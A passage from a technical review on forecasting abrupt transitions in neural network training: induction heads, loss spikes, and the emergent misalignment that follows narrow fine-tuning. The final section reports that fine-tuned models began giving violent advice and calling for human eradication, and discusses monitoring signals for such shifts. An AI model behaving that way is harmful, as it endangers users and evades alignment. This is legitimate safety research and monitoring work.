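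The match between the stages and behaviour is good evidence that the LLC responds to real changes in the network. The first four stages also appeared in all five runs with different random starts, although the last stage split further in three of them. But Hoogland and colleagues identified every stage after the fact. They smoothed the LLC curve, looked for places where its slope against the logarithm of time was zero, and then searched for matching changes in behaviour. Smoothing uses measurements from both sides of a boundary, so someone watching the run live could not have placed the boundaries this way. The stages they found also depend on the spacing of the snapshots, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for calling a slope zero.

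The fall in the LLC during LM3 starts 2,000 steps before the stage in which induction heads form, so it could look like a warning, but such a fall is not specific to induction heads. The researchers also trained a one-layer network, which cannot form induction heads, and its estimated LLC fell between steps 400 and 900. An alarm triggered by a falling LLC would have been false in that run. This is a single negative run, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

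An earlier sign appeared in the weights during LM2. The heads that would later form the circuit began to write to and read from the same directions in the network's internal activations before its outputs or attention patterns changed measurably. Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished network. A live monitor would have to check all 64 pairs of heads across the two layers, which would make false alarms more likely.

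They also tested the Hessian in a transformer of about 50,000 parameters that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues and its largest eigenvalues revealed only one of the four stage boundaries that the LLC showed. General measures of curvature therefore did poorly, but the experiment did not track the small eigenvalues, so it did not test critical slowing down.

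Computing time is another obstacle to using LLC estimates during live training. The main set of estimates for the two-layer language model took about 200 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about 6 hours for training. Even with fewer sampling chains, the estimates for each extra run took longer than the training.

### A forecast made before training starts

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, predicted when induction heads form from the training settings alone. They fitted a formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters:

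U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

U is the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form, B is the number of text sequences in each batch, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence (the context size). Doubling the batch size therefore means the heads begin to form after about 23 per cent fewer steps. But each step then uses twice as many tokens, so the model needs about 55 per cent more text to reach the same point. The number of parameters made no significant difference.

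The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. The number of tokens is U × B × C, so both sides of the comparison contain the batch and context sizes, which varied greatly between models. A stricter test is to fit the formula to four fifths of the models and predict the number of steps for the rest. In five such tests, the formula explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation. Individual errors can be large. For batches of 16 and a context of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 1,900 steps, while three runs with different random starts averaged about 2,900.

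The random seed mattered less. In the six settings that the researchers repeated with three seeds each, the standard deviation of the formation time was about 2 to 16 per cent.

Whether induction heads formed depended on two statistics of the training data, which Aoyama and colleagues varied across 60 models trained on artificial text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed when reliability was 0.3 or higher but not when it was 0.1 or 0.2. At a reliability of 0.1, they did not form at any frequency tested. In a separate experiment on natural text, more repetition made the heads develop faster and end up stronger but had no significant effect on when they started to form.

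This kind of forecast has the longest possible lead time and needs no monitoring. But it is the same for every run with the same settings, so it can't distinguish runs that transition early from runs that transition late, or detect that something has gone wrong in a particular run.

### Thirty runs with identical settings

After the experiments on grokking, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed, to predict the differences that remain when the settings are fixed. Each token depended on the one before it, and he repeated parts of the text at varying distances so that induction heads would be useful and a network couldn't rely on fixed positions instead. The event to forecast was a copy advantage of at least 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. Copy advantage measures how much a network gains from repetition when it reads random sequences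 that occur twice.

The alarm used the previous-token head. At each evaluation, Howe measured how strongly the heads in the first layer attended to the preceding token, and raised the alarm when the highest score reached 0.10. For comparison, he tested an alarm based on the training loss, with the threshold that worked best in hindsight.

| Alarm | Rank correlation between alarm and event | Median lead |
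|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

The events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so 975 steps is about 15 per cent of the time to the event. Both alarms put the runs in almost the same order, but the loss alarm mostly detected a transition that had already begun, and in at least one run it came 25 steps late. Howe had planned to compare the alarms by rank correlation alone, but they tie on that measure, so judging a forecast also requires its lead time.

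In Howe's runs, the alarms moved with the events and always came between 825 and 1,125 steps before them, which made them useful for prediction. In Xu's grokking experiments, by contrast, the lead varied far more than the step of the alarm. An observer who knew only the settings of Howe's runs could place the event within a range of 1,750 steps. Once the alarm had gone off, Howe could narrow this to an interval of 300 steps. He set the interval's width from the errors in 15 of the runs, aiming to cover 90 per cent of events, and it covered all of the events in the other 15.

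This warning is based on knowledge of a mechanism. The previous-token score is an average of attention weights, so calculating it requires no curvature, free energy or estimate of critical slowing down. The correlation doesn't prove that the previous-token head determines when the event happens, because some runs may simply learn faster and reach both milestones sooner. That would also explain why the loss ranks the runs so well. One early sign, a small improvement in copying before the main jump, had a correlation of only −0.03 with the jump's timing.

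### Negative runs and blind tests

Howe trained 15 further networks in which induction heads could not form. Ten had two layers but were trained on the same language without repetition, and five were trained with repetition but had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them. In the runs without repetition, the previous-token score never rose above 0.061. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form in these runs and cause false alarms. They didn't, because in this language the current token is enough to predict the next one unless the text repeats.

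He then held the rule fixed, including its forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and applied it to networks trained under new conditions.

| Test | Events inside the interval | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings, runs not used for calibration | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 975 steps (all 30 runs) |
| Wider network and less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 1,012 steps |
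| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 988 steps |

These are the strongest forecasting results so far for abrupt transitions in language models, but the false-alarm rate is uncertain despite the row of zeros. An alarm that never goes off in 15 negative runs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 18 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The negative runs in the table were also easy cases, because a previous-token head would not have been useful in any of them.

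### A language in which the simple alarm fails

Howe removed this advantage by designing a second kind of language, in which the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one. A network now benefits from a previous-token head even if the text never repeats. The simple alarm gave a false alarm in all ten negative runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. Previous-token heads are necessary for induction heads, but they also have other uses.

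Howe corrected the alarm by requiring two signs at the same evaluation, a previous-token score above its threshold and an early improvement in copying. Neither worked alone, since the copying signal also gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs. The combined alarm gave no false alarms in the ten negative runs of the new language or in the ten runs of the original language without repetition. In the ten runs where induction heads formed, it ranked the events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had specified the combination before running the test.

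It is unclear which part of the repaired alarm predicts when the event will happen. In the new language, previous-token heads can form very early, so the copying signal probably determines when the combined alarm goes off. Yet in the original language, an early improvement in copying had almost no relation to the timing of the event. The combined alarm ranked ten runs perfectly, but this doesn't show that it would time events equally well in a third type of language. It raised no false alarms in ten negative runs, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

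### When the fixed lead breaks down

The alarm came about 975 steps before the event, but this lead depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. An interval fixed in steps would have missed these events.

Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found a more stable relation. The alarm typically came after 84 per cent of the time to the event, and always between 74 and 90 per cent. This gives

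event ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm,

with a forecast interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times that step. Howe fixed this interval in advance and tested it at a new learning rate, where it covered all five events without a false alarm.

The more general rule is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, its interval runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500. This interval is 1,375 steps wide, compared with 300 for the original rule, and only slightly narrower than the 1,750 steps spanned by the original 30 events. The general rule therefore adds little when earlier runs with the same settings show when the transition happens, but it is more useful when the settings have changed and there are no earlier runs to consult.

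Howe has no explanation for the fraction of 84 per cent. He hypothesizes that different things the network could learn compete for the gradient, so an easier pattern delays the induction heads. An earlier study, *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, gives this some support. It trains transformers on sequences whose statistics they have to infer from the context. The networks first use the frequencies of single tokens and then switch rapidly to pairs, and the experiments suggest that the simpler solution delays the better one. Such a delay could explain why the transition comes late, but not why the warning should come at a constant fraction of the time.

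### Evidence from public checkpoints

Howe also examined five training runs from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published snapshots, or checkpoints, from many points in training. The models had 70 to 410 million parameters. At 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score had already reached 0.37, while the induction score was 0.019 and the copy advantage 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint, the induction score was 0.93 and the copy advantage 9.7 nats. In four of the five runs, the previous-token alarm also came before the best alarm based on the loss.

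The order was the same in two generations of OLMo, another family of open models.

| Model family | Last checkpoint before the event | Previous-token score there | Copy advantage there | Event seen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 8 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion tokens | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion tokens |

These checks show that previous-token heads also form before induction heads in ordinary text and in models from different developers. The checkpoints are too far apart to show how accurate a forecast would have been. For OLMo-2, the event could have happened anywhere within a span of 20 billion tokens. All these models later acquired induction heads, so they provide no evidence about false alarms.

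The five Pythia runs made the transition between the same two checkpoints, steps 512 and 1,000, which fits Aoyama and colleagues' finding that timing depends on batch and context size and not on model size. But with Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences and context of 2,048 tokens, their formula predicts that the heads begin to form at about step 400, and Howe found almost no sign of them at step 512.

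Howe argues that public models can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs because each configuration has only one run. Some configurations now have more. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the PolyPythias, which repeat the smaller Pythia models with other random seeds. But their checkpoints are saved at the same steps for every seed, so differences of a few dozen steps between seeds still wouldn't show. Detecting them would require retraining the models and saving checkpoints much more often during the first thousand steps.

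The Pythia checkpoints also show that a model can lose a capability. In the 70-million-parameter model, the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. An alarm that can go off only once would not detect such a loss.

### Larger models and other capabilities

No comparable test of a loss-surface signal exists for larger language models. Studies of larger models during training in 2025 and 2026 mostly measured activations or behaviour. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) finds three phases in how the internal representations of Pythia and OLMo models spread out and contract. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) examines how activations change from layer to layer in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Two of its measurements jump together between steps 256 and 512, just before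 the interval in which the smaller Pythia models gained induction heads. The jump might be a precursor, but the study doesn't test it as one, and a jump in a single run could have many causes.

*Finite-Size Gradient Transport* comes closer to measuring the loss surface by using the change in weights between checkpoints as a substitute for the gradient. However, its checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the whole transition to induction heads fits into one interval. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses even more widely spaced checkpoints, roughly 20 billion tokens apart, to compare the order in which models of up to 13 billion parameters acquire different skills. Existing checkpoints can show the order of slow changes but are too sparse to show whether some curvature shrinks in the last few hundred steps before a fast change.

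Howe's method has been tested only on induction heads, which are an unusually convenient case. They form in almost every transformer with at least two layers, their mechanism is simple, and researchers already knew which component forms first. Other skills may develop differently. *Beyond Induction Heads* studies networks that must infer a task from examples, and finds that they acquire this ability in several phases, with a different circuit in each. A forecaster would need to know which circuit leads to the next, and an alarm for the first phase might be of little use for predicting the last.

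*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a capability may appear suddenly even though its mechanism developed gradually. This is a reason to use internal measurements, which could reveal progress that behavioural tests miss. But for most capabilities that worry safety researchers, nobody yet knows which internal measurement to make.

The evidence for the forecasts also comes from a single author. Howe published his predictions before the runs, but in his own code repository rather than an independent registry. He reports several failed predictions, including the simple alarm's failure in the second language, which makes selective reporting less likely but doesn't replace replication. Replication should take few resources, because the code and data are public and all the experiments ran on one consumer graphics card.

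The method would be much harder to apply to the largest models. A company usually trains such a model once, so it has no identical runs from which to calibrate an interval. It also has no negative runs. Howe suggests making them by removing the training data that a capability depends on or changing the architecture so that the capability can't form. For induction heads, this meant deleting repeated text or a layer. For a capability such as planning or deception, researchers would first have to find which data or components it depends on.

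## Loss spikes, where curvature grows too large for the learning rate

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss, which often recovers within a few steps. Spikes often occur when the curvature grows until every step of gradient descent overshoots the minimum, whereas critical slowing down occurs when the curvature falls to zero. The learning rate alone determines the curvature at which overshooting begins, so an alarm based on it needs no fitted threshold, unlike one based on the commutator defect. But networks that train normally also spend much of their training at this limit, so crossing it is a poor warning sign.

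### The limit on a parabola

As in the background section, each step of gradient descent on a parabola of curvature k multiplies the distance x from the minimum by 1 − ηk. The distance shrinks as long as this multiplier lies between −1 and 1. It grows once the multiplier drops below −1, which happens when

k > 2/η.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature limit is 200. At a curvature of 202, the multiplier is −1.02, so x jumps back and forth across the minimum and lands 2 per cent farther away each time.

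If every step also adds random noise of fixed strength, the multiplier m determines both standard warning statistics. The lag-1 autocorrelation equals m, and the variance equals the noise variance divided by 1 − m².

| Curvature k | Autocorrelation m | Variance, relative to the noise | After a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 50 | Slow return from one side |
| 10 | 0.90 | 5.3 | Faster return |
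| 100 | 0 | 1 | Back in a single step |
| 190 | −0.90 | 5.3 | Oscillation that dies out |
| 199 | −0.99 | 50 | Oscillation that dies out slowly |
| 202 | −1.02 | No stable value | Growing oscillation |

The variance rises towards both ends of the table, but the autocorrelation approaches +1 at one end and −1 at the other. An alarm based on the usual test for critical slowing down, which requires both statistics to rise, would miss an approaching spike because the autocorrelation falls before one. Readings two steps apart have a correlation of m², which approaches 1 at both ends, so the two cases look alike in a log of every second step.

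### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained image classifiers by gradient descent on the whole training set at every step, which removes the noise of random batches. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers, trained on 5,000 small photographs. The network's sharpness rose almost continuously as long as it was below the limit. They call this tendency progressive sharpening and could not explain it.

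At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 and the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. The oscillation was small at first, so the loss kept falling and spiked only about 215 steps later. This gives advance warning, but the lead time depends on how large the oscillation is at the crossing and how far the sharpness exceeds the limit. An oscillation that grows by 2 per cent per step takes about 350 steps to grow a thousandfold, whereas at a sharpness of 220, where the multiplier is −1.2, it grows by 20 per cent per step and takes 38.

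The network didn't diverge after the spike. Its sharpness stayed at or just above 200, while the loss fluctuated in the short term but fell in the long term. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. In another run they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, and the sharpness immediately began rising again and kept rising until it reached the new limit.

### How a network stabilises itself

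*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a model that has two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. Its minima form a curved valley along w₁w₂ = 1. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², which has its smallest value, 2, at w₁ = w₂ = 1.

With a learning rate of 0.5, the curvature limit is 4. The point w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.51 is almost a minimum, but its curvature is 4.26. When training starts there, the weights bounce between the walls of the valley, and the loss climbs from 0.0002 to about 0.012 in 20 steps. The bouncing also moves the weights along the valley towards its flatter part. Once the curvature falls below 4, the oscillation dies out and the loss returns to zero.

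Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, show that this happens quite generally. At a distance x from the valley floor, a sharpness S adds about Sx²/2 to the loss. Moving to where S is smaller therefore lowers the loss, and the pull in that direction grows with the square of the oscillation. If y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the approximate equations are

x(t+1) = −(1 + ηy) x(t)

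y(t+1) = y(t) + η(α − βx²/2).

Here α is the rate of progressive sharpening, and β measures how strongly the oscillation pushes the sharpness down. While x is small, y rises. When y becomes positive, x starts to grow, and once x exceeds √(2α/β), the sharpness falls. When the sharpness drops below the limit, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again. A smaller oscillation at the start of a cycle leads to a larger swing later in it. The derivation assumes that only one direction is unstable at a time.

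This feedback makes sharpness less useful as an alarm. An alarm set at 2/η would go off early in training and then stay on or flicker for the rest of the run. Cohen and colleagues found that networks reached this limit at every reasonable learning rate on their standard image task, so the alarm would also go off in runs with no damaging spike. Sharpness is even harder to use when training on random batches, because it doesn't settle at a fixed value and can stay well below 2/η when the batches are small. The later theory in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) accurately predicts the average path of small networks at the edge of stability, but it averages out the oscillations from which spikes develop.

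### Adam's rescaled curvature

Most language models train with Adam or a close relative, which gives each parameter its own step size. Adam keeps a running average v of each parameter's squared gradient g,

v(t) = β₂ v(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g(t)²,

and divides the parameter's step by √v. It also averages the gradient itself over recent steps, with a weight β₁. The relevant curvature is therefore the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian, in which each row is divided by its parameter's √v. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, give the limit for this rescaled sharpness as

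(2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁) η),

which is 38/η for the usual β₁ of 0.9. When they trained networks with Adam on the full training set, the rescaled sharpness rose to this value and hovered there. The ordinary sharpness usually kept rising, because Adam shortens its steps where gradients are large and can move into sharper regions. Someone who tracks only the ordinary sharpness of such a network thus learns little about its stability.

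The rescaled sharpness can also rise while the loss surface stays the same. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, ran Adam on the parabola x²/2, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Plain gradient descent is stable there at any learning rate below 2, but Adam produced spikes at much lower rates. As x approached zero, the gradients shrank and so did v, until η/√v reached about 38.

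A spike becomes large when v reacts too slowly. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the rescaled curvature crossed the limit at step 782. The gradients began to grow, but v kept shrinking by 1 per cent per step until step 845, because it still mostly averaged old, small gradients. By then the rescaled curvature was about 37 per cent above its value at the crossing. With β₂ = 0.5, v responded almost at once, and the rescaled curvature stayed near the limit without a spike.

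In one situation, this account predicts when a spike will occur. *COPUS* (2026) describes training runs in which the batch size and learning rate increase together partway through. Just after the increase, v still reflects the gradients of the smaller batches, so the steps are too large until v catches up. The loss recovered from these spikes within a few steps.

### What researchers measured before spikes

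To predict spikes more precisely, Bai and colleagues measure curvature along the gradient instead of along the sharpest direction. A step of gradient descent changes the loss by approximately

−η|g|² + (η²/2) gᵀHg,

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. The change is positive when gᵀHg/|g|², the curvature along the gradient, exceeds 2/η. This quantity is a precise indicator because the condition says, to second order, that the very next step will raise the loss. For the same reason, it gives almost no lead time.

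Three studies from late 2026 examined other quantities. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (Karlov and Kravatskiy, 2026) tested alarms computed from ordinary training logs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, includes a statistical analysis of the spikes in a 375-billion-parameter model. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) studied rounding errors in language models.

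| Study | Networks | Quantity tracked | Lead time | Predicted or explained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Small network, one spike | Rescaled sharpness | 5 epochs | Limit known from theory, timing examined afterwards |
| Bai and colleagues | Transformer with 10 million parameters, 7 spikes | Rescaled curvature along the gradient | None | Matched afterwards |
| Karlov and Kravatskiy | Small transformers, 23 spikes | Loss, weight size and other logs | Up to 500 steps | Predicted with rules fixed in advance |
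| *K2-Horizon* | 375 billion parameters | Size of the gradient | At most 10 steps | Fitted afterwards |
| Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues | 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters | Rounding error in the output layer | Not given in steps | Explained afterwards, supported by interventions |

In the small network, the rescaled sharpness crossed the limit at epoch 179, and the spike came at epoch 184, when the curvature along the gradient crossed it too. In another small network, the rescaled sharpness was above the limit at ten points, but only seven spikes followed. For the transformer, Bai and colleagues smoothed the curvature along the gradient by taking the lowest of three successive values. The smoothed curvature matched all seven spikes, but one of the three values comes from the following step, so it isn't available when the alarm is needed. The curvature also exceeded the limit in the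 one representative spike they examined in a 187-million-parameter model.

Only Karlov and Kravatskiy scored their alarms as forecasts. They trained transformers on addition modulo 97 and defined a spike as at least a tenfold rise in the loss. They fixed each rule on one set of runs and tested it on 16 others. Several simple rules gave an alarm in the 500 steps before each of the 23 spikes. One used the correlation between successive fluctuations in the size of the weights, and another used only the lowest recent loss. A more elaborate rule, which estimated the complexity of the loss curve, caught 22. The success of the lowest-loss rule fits the account of Adam, because gradients tend to shrink as the loss falls, and v shrinks with them.

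These rules gave about 2.3 to 2.4 false alarms per 10,000 steps, or a little over 20 in the test runs, nearly one for every real spike. About half of all alarms were correct, which is much better than chance because the 500-step windows before the spikes covered only about an eighth of the steps tested. However, the networks were tiny, and the rules were tested on the same four training recipes used to choose them.

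The evidence from the 375-billion-parameter model is much less encouraging. *K2-Horizon* relates the chance that a spike starts at a given step to the size of the gradient in earlier steps. Gradient size 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably help predict a spike. In the last ten steps, a one-standard-deviation increase in gradient size was associated with nearly double the odds of a spike, though *K2-Horizon* cautions that this increase may already be part of the spike. In the first training phase, a spike began about once every 2,500 steps on the path that led to the final model, so even doubled odds mean a chance of only about one in 1,300 at any given step.

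One episode suggests that some other quantity may give an earlier sign. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Training restarted repeatedly from a checkpoint at step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within a few steps of it. After a deeper rollback to step 196,000, training passed the same point without a spike. The weights and Adam's averages at step 199,500 had apparently already made the network vulnerable, nearly 40 steps before the loss changed noticeably. The data alone are unlikely to explain the spikes. In smaller models, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues likewise found that skipping the batches that triggered spikes only postponed them.

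### Spikes that come from rounding

Some spikes have causes other than curvature. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues focus on failures they call time bombs, in which the loss starts to rise late in a long run and never recovers. The cause is in the output layer, which computes a score for every possible next token. Adam makes all these scores drift together. With exact arithmetic the drift would be harmless, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

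But computers store the scores with limited precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the gaps between representable numbers grow as the numbers get larger. Scores of 1.2 and 1.7 stay distinct, but if both rise by 256, they round to the same value, 258, and the model gives the two tokens equal probability.

The researchers measured this rounding error by computing the scores from the same internal activations at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Lowering the precision of the output layer made the failure happen earlier, and computing that layer in 32 bits kept the runs stable until they ended. These results are good evidence that the rounding error caused the failures. The scores drifted in the stable 32-bit runs too, so an alarm based on the size of the scores would have been false there. The study doesn't set an alarm threshold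 for the rounding error or report how much warning one would have given.

### Warm-up and clipping

If curvature is too high for the learning rate, one remedy is to move the network to a flatter region before using the full rate. *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) explains the common practices of warm-up and gradient clipping in this way. Warm-up starts with a tiny learning rate and raises it gradually. Clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, which reduces the step in regions of high curvature.

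During warm-up, the limit 2/η falls as the learning rate η rises. When the limit reaches the network's sharpness, training becomes slightly unstable, and the resulting oscillation pushes the network towards flatter regions. In one experiment, an image network without normalisation layers diverged within three steps at a learning rate of 0.1. With a warm-up of 1,000 steps to the same rate, its sharpness fell along with the limit, and it trained normally.

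Across the image and language tasks tested, training succeeded only when networks reached a region with sharpness at or below about 2/η. Networks that diverged were above this limit shortly before they diverged. A single measurement of sharpness before training did not reliably predict the outcome, because some networks started above the limit and trained well, while others, including two kinds of transformer, started below it and diverged after their sharpness rose rapidly in the first steps.

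Clipping doesn't prevent all spikes. The 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* trained with clipping throughout and still had 376 spikes across its two phases, including those in stretches of training that engineers later discarded. The clipping method also affects how often gradients jump. In otherwise comparable runs, *CAST* (2026) counted 1 sudden jump in gradient size with its own method, 6 with another and 75 with a third. An alarm based on gradient size would need a new threshold for each method.

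### Measuring sharpness in large models

Researchers usually measure sharpness by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian until it lines up with the sharpest direction. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain why researchers rarely do this for large models. It can take hundreds of multiplications, and the fast attention code that these models use often can't compute second derivatives. Most studies have therefore used models with around 10 million parameters.

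Their substitute, critical sharpness, needs no second derivatives. They search for the smallest learning rate, ηc, at which a step in the direction of the next update would raise the loss. Critical sharpness is 2/ηc, and finding it takes five or six evaluations of the loss. With this method they showed that progressive sharpening continues in OLMo-2 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also calculated that weight decay lowers Adam's limit only slightly, from 38,000 to 37,998 with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.1.

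Critical sharpness takes less compute to measure than ordinary sharpness, but it may give less warning. In small networks trained on the full data set, ordinary sharpness rose steadily towards the limit, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to it, because the update was at first barely aligned with the sharpest direction. With smaller batches, both measures rose gradually from the start. Kalra and colleagues did not test whether critical sharpness predicts spikes.

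A rise in sharpness is also harmless when the limit rises with it. Most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, which raises the limit, 2/η, and lets the network move into sharper regions. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found this in several language models, using the effect of small random changes to the weights as a stand-in for sharpness. An alarm should therefore compare the rescaled sharpness with the current limit, not with its own past values.

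### Spikes that heal and changes that last

A spike can leave the function a network computes unchanged. In the model with two weights, the product w₁w₂ is 1 both before and after the spike, and only the model's position in the valley changes. Many spikes in large models look similarly harmless. In the first phase of the 375-billion-parameter run, half of the spikes on the path to the final model lasted four steps or fewer.

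Other spikes do damage. In one discarded stretch of that run, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model from the same project, describes rolling back only such wide spikes, because they sometimes reduced performance on other tasks. Training of a chemistry model in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) hit what its developers call irreversible steps, after which the loss never recovered. They prevented these by lowering β₂ and moving the normalisation layers.

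A spike can also accompany useful learning. Karlov and Kravatskiy cite earlier work on grokking in which validation accuracy often improved around the spikes, as the network's internal features changed rapidly. Bai and colleagues classify the spikes in their transformers as neutral, benign, malignant or catastrophic, and consider telling them apart precisely an open problem. Researchers can't tell from a spike's height or a return to the old loss whether anything lasting has changed, since two networks with the same loss can have learned different things. They have to compare the model's behaviour on other tasks before and after the spike.

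## Emergent misalignment in fine-tuning, where the gradient and behaviour change at different times

Developers often adapt a finished language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples. This can change the model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including violent advice and calls for human eradication. They call this emergent misalignment.

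Emergent misalignment depends on the harmful content of the examples, not just on further training. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance. All eight data sets caused broad misalignment, while good advice on the same subjects did not. Fine-tuning runs are short and cheap, so researchers can repeat them with different data and random seeds.

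### A single direction that turns

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, created cleaner examples of the effect, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. Their models gave coherent answers 99 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent in earlier work, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. To study the training itself, they froze the original model and trained only a tiny addition to it, called a rank-1 adapter. If a layer normally turns its input x into Wx, the adapter changes this to

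Wx + c (A·x) B.

Training adjusts only the vectors A and B. B is the direction the adapter adds to the model's activations, A·x determines how much of B to add for a given input, and c is a fixed scale.

B turned sharply over a short stretch of training, and the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) peaked at about the same time. One can locate the turn by subtracting B's position at step t from its positions five steps earlier and five steps later, then taking the cosine of the angle between the two differences. The cosine is −1 if B moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns through a right angle and +1 if it doubles back. This method requires five more steps of training after step t, so it can't identify a turn as it happens.

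The behavioural change was hard to see in the ordinary model, so Turner and colleagues scaled up the adapter at each checkpoint and tested the amplified model. Misaligned answers increased sharply close to the time of the rotation. Amplification shows that the adapter has learned a harmful direction, even if B is still too short to change many answers at its normal scale. The behaviour of the model people would use can therefore change later than the amplified test suggests.

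### Measuring change in what a model writes

Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, measured behaviour without amplifying it. Their approach builds on a method from Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, which compares the texts a model produces before and after a given checkpoint. If p and q are the probabilities of a text on the two sides, one of the measures in that paper is

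D = ½ Σ (p − q)² / (p + q),

summed over all possible texts. D is 0 if the two sides are indistinguishable and 1 if they have no text in common. A peak in D marks a rapid change in output, whatever kind of change it is.

Arnold and Lörch used order parameters written in plain English to find out what changed. Each describes a property, such as how aligned or how wordy an answer is, and another language model scores the texts for it. Replacing a text with its score can only discard information, so D for the scores is never larger than D for the full texts. Dividing D for the scores by D for the full texts gives the share of the total change that the property captures.

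Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed later in training than the peak in the gradient norm indicated. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that alignment accounted for only about 3 per cent of the total change in these experiments. Alignment was also the last property to degrade, after the changes in style and persona had peaked.

A harmful change can be a small share of the total change in output. If misaligned answers rise from 0 to 20 per cent, D for that property is only 0.11, whereas if short answers rise from 10 to 90 per cent, D is 0.64. A monitor that tracks the total change would therefore react mostly to style.

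A single misalignment score can also combine very different behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed widely in which of the eight had become worse.

### Whether the gradient peak is a warning

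Training computes the gradient anyway, and in Arnold and Lörch's experiments it peaked before the behaviour changed. But the peak may just mark the middle of learning the fine-tuning task. The adapter's effect depends on the product of its matrices A and B, so it resembles the linear network with one hidden layer described earlier. When that network reproduces a pattern of strength h with strength s², its loss without weight decay is s⁴ − 2hs². The gradient is largest at s² = h/3, when the loss has completed 56 per cent of its fall.

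With time measured in units of 1/(4h), s² takes 3.9 units to grow from 1 per cent of its final value to its value at the gradient peak. If answers to unrelated questions become harmful only once s² reaches 90 per cent of its final value, the harmful answers appear 2.9 units after the peak. This delay occurs even though the surface has only one transition. Real adapters are more complicated, partly because A starts with random values that are not especially small. The model also doesn't explain the rotation.

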